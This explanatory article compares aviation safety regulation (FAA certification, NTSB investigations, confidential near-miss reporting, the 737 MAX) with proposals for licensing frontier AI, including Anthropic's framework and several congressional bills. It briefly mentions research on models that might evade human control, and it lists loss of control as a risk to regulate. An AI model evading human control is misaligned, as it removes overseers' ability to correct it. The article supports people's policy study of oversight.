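# The aviation safety analogy for AI regulation and the "FAA for AI" debate

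## How does aviation keep flying safe?

The aviation safety analogy is the argument that governments should oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) much as they oversee flying. Writers on AI policy cite aviation because it began as a dangerous new technology and became one of the safest ways to travel. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, the aviation professor Higgins compares today's AI industry to the early years of flight, when flying was far deadlier than it is now.

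The comparison mostly involves three US institutions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes safety rules, approves aircraft designs and enforces the rules. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but cannot regulate. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects confidential reports of hazards and near misses (events that could have caused an accident but did not).

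### Approval before service

A company that wants to sell a new airliner must first obtain a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the work into seven phases. The company briefs the agency on the proposed aircraft and applies. They then agree on the "certification basis", the rules that the design must meet. If existing rules do not fit a novel feature, the FAA can add special conditions, or accept a different safeguard if the company shows that it protects equally well. The company knows the standard before it gathers most of its evidence.

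The company next drafts a certification plan for each regulation, stating the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations it will use to show compliance. The FAA reviews the plans and sets the criteria for accepting the results. Once the company has built prototypes, inspectors check that they match the design, since test flights would prove little if the aircraft differed from it. The FAA then authorises and oversees flight tests, and the company corrects the faults they expose. Finally, a certification board verifies that the design has met every requirement, and the FAA issues the type certificate. A new type takes five to nine years to certify, according to the FAA. A changed version of an existing type, such as the Boeing 737 MAX, typically takes three to five years.

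An aeroplane needs more than a type certificate before anyone may fly it, according to the textbook *Airworthiness*. To manufacture the design in quantity, the company also needs a production certificate, which the FAA grants after auditing its factory and quality controls. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. Under *Part 21*, the FAA's regulation on certification procedures, this certifies that the aircraft conforms to its approved design and "is in a condition for safe operation".

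The FAA continues to oversee an aircraft type for as long as it flies. If the agency learns of an unsafe condition in aircraft already in service, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or modify the affected aircraft. It can also require the manufacturer to submit a corrected design.

The FAA's certification service has a little over 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists, too few to check everything themselves. US law therefore allows the agency to delegate certification work to approved staff at manufacturers, including inspecting finished aircraft and issuing airworthiness certificates. The FAA maintains that it has never let companies certify themselves, and that some form of delegation has existed since the 1920s. These employees still check the work of the company that pays them. In 2022 the agency required manufacturers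 to investigate any allegation of interference with them and to report the results.

Carmakers, by contrast, certify their own compliance with detailed federal standards and may sell a new model without waiting for government approval. If a car breaks the rules, the maker faces recalls and fines. Sclair (2024) compares the two systems in *Enforcement before or after* and quotes the writer Maxwell Tabarrok, who argues that advance approval makes the FAA overcautious because the public blames it for any fault it missed. Sclair, who publishes an aviation newspaper, believes that insurers and investors would demand nearly the same aircraft even without FAA certification, and that innovation would speed up. He offers no evidence for this beyond his own judgement.

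### The one-in-a-billion target

Much of the evidence in an airliner's application concerns what happens when equipment breaks. Engineers list the possible "failure conditions", such as the loss of all hydraulic power, and grade each by its worst effects. The more severe the effects, the rarer the condition must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the scale for large aeroplanes:

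| Grade | Effects | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in 1 billion |

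The FAA's lowest category of probability is "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects the condition to occur during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of the type. If a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a condition with a probability of one in a billion per hour has about a 6% chance of occurring even once in the fleet's 60 million hours.

No test programme could observe a rate that low, so engineers have to argue for it. They start from the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. The designer assumes that any one part will fail and provides another means of doing its job. A catastrophe then requires at least two failures, and engineers can multiply their probabilities.

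Suppose an aircraft has a main system and a backup that can fail without anyone noticing. If the backup fails on average once in a million hours and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it is already broken at any moment is at most about one in 1,000. If the main system also fails once in a million flight hours, the chance of losing both is one in 1,000 times one in a million, or one in a billion per flight hour. If the main system failed ten times as often, keeping the same overall risk would require a backup with only a one in 10,000 chance of a hidden fault. The designer could achieve this with a more reliable part or more frequent checks. The FAA uses the same trade-off in its guidance, although it prefers designs that reveal such faults at once.

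Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Two pumps on the same power supply may stop together, and the FAA treats multiple failures as one unless the applicant can show that they have no common cause. Much of the design work therefore goes into keeping redundant systems physically and functionally separate.

The figure comes from rough reasoning about Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a ceiling of one in ten million per flight hour for all system failures combined. Adding up the failure probabilities for every design was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the ceiling equally among them, which allowed each one in a billion.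 The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each failure condition, though writers on the subject often apply it to catastrophic events as a whole. The FAA also does not treat it as a goal for the accident rate. Because data on component failures are seldom precise, the agency will accept a calculated result up to about three times the limit. But a calculation that meets the limit is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

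The FAA acknowledges that the method also has gaps. The agency does not think pilot errors can feasibly be quantified, and relies instead on specialists to judge whether a crew can notice a problem and respond in time. It may also be impossible to test every state of complex, highly integrated systems, including those that depend on software. For these systems, the agency accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process of setting requirements, checking that they are complete and verifying that the design meets them. The worse the possible effects of a malfunction, the more rigorous the process must be.

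### Lighter rules for smaller aircraft

These demands apply in full only to large airliners. In *Personal aviation is about to get interesting*, the economist Dourado describes the FAA's "safety continuum", under which the rules loosen as fewer people are exposed to the risk. Aircraft with up to 19 passenger seats still need a type certificate but can meet less prescriptive standards. Light-sport aircraft need no type certificate but must follow standards agreed within the industry. Amateurs may build and fly experimental aircraft that meet no particular design standard, subject to limits that protect other people. The loosest rules apply to ultralights under 254 pounds, which people may fly without training in daylight over unpopulated areas.

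Part of the reasoning is that airline passengers cannot judge or control the risk, and that a large aircraft endangers more people on the ground. The FAA also holds that excessive certification costs can reduce safety by keeping better equipment out of aircraft. Dourado adds that the lower tiers serve as a proving ground, noting that builders of experimental aircraft used composite materials for decades before Boeing made most of the 787 airliner from them. But the freedom of the lower tiers also brings more risk, and in most years experimental aircraft have had about twice the fatal accident rate of light-sport aircraft.

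### Investigation without blame

Certification cannot anticipate every failure, and the regulator's own decisions may contribute to a crash. Congress made the Department of Commerce responsible for investigating aircraft accidents in 1926, and the Civil Aeronautics Board took over in 1940. In 1967 the job moved to the new NTSB, an independent agency inside the Department of Transportation, which also housed the FAA. A 1974 act removed the NTSB from the department, effective in 1975. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Congress reasoned that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" because an accident might reveal deficiencies in the system the department ran and regulated.

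The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. It had 416 staff in September 2025 and takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year across all forms of transport, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). It can evaluate other safety agencies but has no authority to make rules or take enforcement action.

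At the start of a major investigation, the aircraft's operator must keep the wreckage, recorders and records as undisturbed as possible until investigators take charge. A "go-team" of specialists travels to the site and sets up a command post nearby, usually in a hotel, according to the NTSB's (2024) guidance to companies. The investigators collect flight logs and maintenance records, interview witnesses and extract the recorders' data, work that the NTSB's *The Investigative Process* calls fact gathering.

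Investigators need help from the companies involved, because the manufacturer and airline know the aircraft best. The NTSB's *The Party System* describes how the board uses that knowledge while limiting the companies' influence. Organisations with relevant expertise become "parties" to the investigation and send technical staff, who report to the NTSB. They may not send lawyers. The parties check the accuracy of the factual reports, which the board places in a public file. They may also submit their own view of the cause, but they take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. In the largest cases, the board members debate that report in a public meeting, decide the "probable cause" and issue safety recommendations. Staff complete most reports under delegated authority, including 1,418 of the 1,436 in 2025.

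The NTSB does not determine legal fault or liability, and it bars questions about either from its hearings. The U.S. Code forbids using any part of a board report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Victims can still sue, but they must prove their case with other evidence. This gives companies and crews less reason to treat the investigation as the start of a lawsuit. If the event proves to be a crime, the police or the FBI take the lead.

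The NTSB can still name those who failed. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight, and investigators found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight to its factory staff. It also listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance of Boeing as a contributing factor, which would have been awkward for an investigator working under the FAA to report.

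The board depends on persuasion to get its recommendations adopted. Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed since 1967. That figure covers every form of transport and leaves out recommendations still open.

### Learning from near misses

In December 1974 an airliner on approach to Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. A crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain shortly before. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, a chapter from the National Academies, reports that this airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached its competitors. The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975.

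Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so within months the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive and analyse the reports instead. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the program protects people who report. NASA stamps the time on a detachable strip that identifies the reporter, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts, who are not allowed to hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline, then delete anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports and is not allowed to use them in enforcement.

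Reporters also gain some protection if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. The agency may still record that a violation took place, but it will impose no fine or suspension if the reporter meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
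- The person sent the report to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known of it.

Confidentiality has limits too. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

ASRS has collected more than two million reports since 1976, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. NASA sends alerts about specific hazards and publishes the anonymised reports in a database. In an interview with the business aviation association NBAA (2012), the programme's director credited the reports with prompting the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical stages of flight. Because reporting is voluntary, the database is better for identifying hazards than for measuring how common they are.

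In 1997, airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to look for risks before they caused accidents. According to Higgins, the group decided early on that airlines would share their data and not compete on safety. A later programme pooled flight data and voluntary reports, and by 2018 it included operators responsible for 99% of US commercial airline operations, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018).

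For example, the pooled reports showed that pilots had begun to distrust the systems that warn them when they fly too close to terrain, because too many warnings seemed false. Analysts identified what set off the false alerts, the team devised two remedies, and reports of nuisance alerts fell. Airlines adopt such remedies voluntarily, but FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks, and they can increase surveillance of any that has not.

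### The safety record

According to the FAA, the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Over the 20 years to 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95%. Higgins estimates that a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline is less than one in 98 million, but this does not reflect the midair collision near Washington that killed 67 people in January 2025. Fatal airline accidents are now so rare that a single crash can change the figures for several years.

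How much each institution contributed is harder to establish. The FAA credits the shared safety work along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, but has not separated their effects.

The system took most of a century to build, and much of it followed crashes. Manufacturers fitted landing-gear warnings after pilots landed with the wheels up. In 1996, after several airliner crashes, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation, which critics thought conflicted with the agency's duty to keep flying safe. Higgins estimates that about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began.

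## Who wants an FAA for AI, and what would it do?

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the US Senate that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing body that September. Their 2025 bill would have made developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

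These were forms of prior approval, a rule under which a company may not release a product until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe. Cole Salvador proposed a detailed version in *Certified Safe*, a 2024 report that cites the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as precedents. His proposal would cover only the largest AI projects. A developer would need one approval before starting a large training run and another before deploying the model. Monitoring would continue after release. Requiring approval before training goes further than aviation regulation, where a company can build a prototype before the FAA has judged the design. Salvador also listed problems a regulator would have to solve, such as deciding what makes a model ready for release and catching developers who deploy without permission.

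*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a body modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rather than the FAA. ICAO, a United Nations agency, sets standards and audits how well each country oversees its own aviation industry, but does not approve aircraft or airlines. The proposed body would similarly certify countries, leaving each government to regulate its own AI companies. Members could refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised chips to them. This would give countries a commercial reason to meet the standards even if the risks did not worry them.

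### Anthropic's proposal

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company that develops the Claude models. In his essay of 10 June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explicitly asks for the FAA model of regulation. He compares AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wants frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time) to be tested and audited, and wants the government to block or reverse the release of any that fall short.

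Amodei previously favoured transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety procedures and test results. He feared that detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would miss the main risks while creating pointless work. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to regulate, and cites the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, one of his company's models.

On the same day Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which fills in the details. It would cover any developer whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. FLOP are floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. The developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules would address four risks:

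- biological weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that could accelerate the other three.

Each developer would publish a safety framework explaining how it evaluates these risks. It would test its models and publish the results when it releases one that is significantly more capable. At least every six months, it would also publish a risk report covering its public models and any substantially riskier ones used inside the company.

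An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would then check the company's account. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and question the company. It would publish a review stating whether it agreed with the company's assessment of each risk.

Anthropic is less definite about what happens if a model looks dangerous. It believes there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter deployment, but offers policymakers a range of options and suggests that they could start with a lighter one. Under the main option, a government agency could step in if:

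- the developer had not completed the required reports or evaluations
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could fine the developer or stop it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use.

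Anthropic also suggests ways to limit the agency. One, which it calls "cabined discretion", would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If the developer and a qualified evaluator both judged a model acceptable, the agency could not block the model, even if government experts disagreed.

### How it compares with a type certificate

An aircraft manufacturer and the FAA agree on the rules in advance, but under Anthropic's proposal the developer writes its own safety framework and certifies each year that it has complied. The closest equivalent to a government passing standard is the phrase "significant risk of catastrophic harm", which the developer and the evaluator would have to interpret. Anthropic acknowledges that AI evaluation is a young field, and researchers dispute whether tests can show that a model is safe.

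An AI developer would also choose its own tests, without a regulator like the FAA to set the pass criteria. The evaluator would examine the models and the company's reasoning. It would be free to publish its disagreements, which is a strength because most certification work in aviation happens out of public view.

The biggest difference is that Anthropic proposes no equivalent of the type certificate, so a developer could release a model unless the agency intervened. The developer would not have to wait for the evaluator's review either. That review covers the latest six-monthly risk report, so a new model could be in public use for months before an outsider published a verdict on it.

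This is closer to carmakers' self-certification, with an outside audit added, than to prior approval. But the framework lacks the detailed federal standards that carmakers must meet.

In October the news site Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

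Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Under the bill, the government would have to show that a model was dangerous, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design is safe. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the bill's language on overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

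Amodei does not expect the aviation comparison to last, because the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and threaten humanity as a whole. He thinks that could call for more aggressive regulation, but he wants to wait until the dangers are clearer before designing it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) already bases its plan on the rules for nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons. Government agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels, with required safeguards for each, and examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear plants and large banks.

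### Other plans in Washington

OpenAI had published its own blueprint eight days before Amodei's essay. It proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, evaluate frontier models before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the blueprint provision by provision and concluded that the evaluation requirement would be meaningful only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Anthropic's plan, by contrast, allows for a veto but does not require an outside review before release.

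President Trump signed an executive order in the same week that set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order created the basic structure of a workable system but failed to make it mandatory.

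The government soon showed that it could stop a release anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Aircraft manufacturers can read the rules before applying for approval, but the administration has not published the framework for AI, so outsiders do not know which models it covers.

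Members of Congress have since drafted legislation that would write such a power into law. On 19 November two Democrats and a Republican in the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would let the government impose civil penalties and use "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). This emergency authority is more like the power to ground an aircraft than the power to certify one.

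The discussion draft that followed in early December went further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that models would have to meet government standards, and that government evaluators inside the companies would test them before internal or public deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities, a power the FAA has never had over aircraft. The emergency power would apply almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months.

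The plans differ most in who would evaluate the models and what the government could do with the results:

| Plan | Evaluator | Government's power over release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | None |
| Anthropic's framework | Independent evaluator | Left open |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Independent evaluator, which can certify itself | Commerce can ask a court to block a model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
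| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Must approve a model before release |
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | Government staff inside the company | Can block models and sets safety standards |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to requiring a type certificate. Of the three bills in the last rows, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties.

### Queues, China and incumbents

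David Sacks, an investor and formerly Trump's adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of a regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks thinks models would wait in long queues for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same limits. He also accuses Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture" by using fear of AI to obtain rules that Anthropic can meet more easily than its competitors can.

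The complaint about queues is reasonable. Certifying an aircraft takes years, whereas Anthropic was selling Fable 5 in June 2026 and Opus 5 by mid-August. A review lasting several months could finish after the developer had moved on to another model. Amodei makes a similar argument about medicine. He worries that regulators who spend seven or eight years on a drug will delay the discoveries that AI makes possible. But he thinks AI itself needs more caution because its risks are new and emerge quickly.

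The proposals include ways to limit the wait. The executive order caps early access at 30 days, OpenAI would impose a deadline on CAISI, and Anthropic would have evaluators review a company's models as a group at regular intervals. But each weakens the check. An evaluator with a month is less likely to find a subtle fault, and a periodic review may come too late to prevent harm.

Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require many providers to pass a security assessment before they offer a service to the public. But these rules mainly concern content and do not show that China would hold back a model because of the risk of a cyberattack or loss of control. Kahn also points out that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.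 Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips from China and coordinating safety rules among democracies, which would spread the burden but not remove it.

Amodei answers the charge of regulatory capture by pointing to the exemptions. He says Anthropic's proposals try to slow the leading companies while giving smaller ones an advantage. The revenue threshold in the June framework is less than 1% of the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was reportedly earning by August, so start-ups would be exempt. However, a serious challenger would probably cross the thresholds long before it caught up with the leaders.

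Kahn concedes that large firms find compliance easier, and he compares AI to restaurants. Chains can spread the cost of food safety rules over many branches, he argues, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weak evidence of how many AI developers would survive, because a restaurant costs far less to start than a frontier AI company.

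### Political misuse

A government could also use the power to block models to punish a company or favour its rivals. The export-control episode made this concern more pressing because the Commerce Department acted against a single company. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June executive order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. By the end of June, some in the industry wanted to return to the previous administration's approach, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

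In his essay, Amodei asks for protection against political favoritism, and the framework would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike. The July version of the FRONTIER Act offered more specific safeguards. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a developer facing an emergency order could seek a rapid hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order, and no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds.

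Such safeguards need not make dangerous models hard to stop. The FRONTIER Act lets the government act first and defend its decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft bill requires it to win in court first. Hashim attributes the draft's caution to Anthropic's experience of being targeted by a "capricious" executive branch.

AI licensing may also face a constitutional objection that aircraft certification does not. A model's numerical weights might count as speech, and American courts are wary of rules that require permission to publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

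### Private evaluators and the Boeing 737 MAX

Amodei would accept either a government evaluator or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. The nearest precedent in aviation is the FAA's delegation of certification work to manufacturers' staff, which can go badly wrong, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could set it off. Boeing had graded an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds.

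The House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role reported undue pressure.

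The FAA had also handed much of its review of MCAS to Boeing. A panel of aviation regulators from several countries found that the agency knew too little about the software to judge it independently. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed four months after the first.

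Congress responded in December 2020 by strengthening the FAA's supervision. The agency must now approve the people who act on its behalf at large manufacturers, and it must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating decisions on critical design features.

Independent AI evaluators would not be the developer's employees, which removes one source of pressure, but Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Hashim, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Anthropic's June framework warned of the same danger and suggested paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them at random.

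Another remedy is to license evaluators. A House draft from June would have required large developers to hire evaluators licensed by CAISI, according to a Q&A from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that a private market for evaluators is necessary. It argues that, with only about five frontier developers, government evaluators could be faster and more independent.

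However, a licence would not have solved the FAA's problem with MCAS, because Boeing's delegates already had the agency's authority. The FAA lacked the information and understanding to challenge them. An AI regulator would need its own experts for the same reason, but "cabined discretion" would stop it from acting on their conclusions. Developers may have to choose evaluators before Congress settles these questions. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

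## Can a general-purpose model be certified like an aircraft?

Even an expert, independent evaluator needs a method for deciding whether a model is safe. Aviation's method works for machines that have a stated purpose and a design engineers can explain. General-purpose AI models have neither, and developers change them far more often than manufacturers change aircraft.

### No fixed task

A type certificate covers an aircraft within stated limits, such as its maximum weight and speed. Regulators want similar limits for AI used in aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests asking applicants what their system is for, what its limits are and what it should not be used for. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot answer fully, because customers may use the same model to write software, plan a holiday or summarise medical records.

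*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two approaches to safety. "Downstream" work evaluates a system for the setting where people will use it, as when engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Most research on frontier models is "upstream" work on what a model might do in any setting, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

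The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that upstream work alone cannot show that a model is safe. A phishing email, for example, is often an ordinary message with a link, and the harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. A developer could reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails. Similarly, most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern general biology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners.

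They allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also think their argument is weaker for accidents than for misuse. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, so a blanket rule favoring either is unhelpful.

The argument rules out certifying a model as safe for every purpose, but a regulator could certify it against a few named dangers, such as the four in Anthropic's framework. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to check whether models can automate a complex cyberattack, so that defenders have early warning. A regulator could run the same test before release. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also predates Claude Mythos Preview, which can break into computers and so gives an attacker much more than a persuasive email.

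Another option is to certify particular uses. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), favours relying on existing agencies, which know their industries and could act sooner than a new AI agency. The report acknowledges that some chatbots may not fall under any agency's authority.

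Checking a system in its real setting can expose faults that earlier tests missed. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that appeared accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Regulators could combine the two options. In aviation, engines already have their own type certificates, but the aircraft manufacturer must still show that the whole aircraft is safe. An AI regulator could check a model for general dangers and leave a hospital's use of it to the medical regulator. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that both layers are necessary, because an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model.

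### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

Aviation software engineers start with written requirements and trace each one to the code that fulfils it. They then check that their tests run all the code. A neural network's behaviour comes from numerical weights set during training, and nobody can trace a particular requirement to the weights that fulfil it.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, add that the usual check on test coverage becomes meaningless for a neural network, because every input exercises all of its neurons to some degree and a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage. All three work for aerospace companies that want to certify such systems.

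Aviation regulators have not yet solved this problem for AI on aircraft. Corrigan and colleagues found that the FAA has the legal authority to regulate it but lacks suitable procedures. The agency's software checks depend on "repeatable and deterministic results" and complete traceability, and they do not cover the quality of training data. The FAA also did not appear to employ the experts it would need to update these checks.

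*A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025) compared policies in the United States, the European Union and China, and concluded that traditional certification cannot cope with AI's opacity and unpredictability. Technical standards were only just emerging, and mostly concerned less critical tasks such as route planning and predictive maintenance. The study reviewed policy documents and did not test any AI system, but the FAA agrees about the basic difficulty. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design.

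New standards are taking a long time. SAE International and EUROCAE have had a joint committee working on AI since 2019. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* gave June 2026 as the target for publishing their standard on machine learning in aircraft. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page later listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. EASA proposed its own rules in November 2025 but left generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

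For now, regulators are keeping AI away from the most critical tasks. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially accept machine learning in components whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. An early FAA project involved a small Collins Aerospace neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore it. Collins described the network's intended operating conditions, training data and test results. The FAA and the company then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance.

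The Collins project suggests dealing with opacity by judging a component on its behaviour and limiting the harm it can do. An interviewee in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* argues that pilots care whether a feature works and warns them when it fails, not whether it contains a neural network. This is reasonable for a tool that recommends altitudes, but a general-purpose model accepts almost any text, so testers can examine only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs.

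### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* per trial, the chance of this record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and higher failure rates make it even less likely. Testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

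Demonstrating aviation's one-in-a-billion target in this way would take three billion flight hours without a failure. That would take a single aircraft about 342,000 years of continuous flying, or a fleet of 1,000 about 342 years.

For an AI model, a regulator might set an easier target of one harmful failure per million sessions. Showing that a model meets this target would require three million sessions without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure. These figures assume that testers recognise every harmful answer. If they spotted only half, they would need six million sessions with no detected failure.

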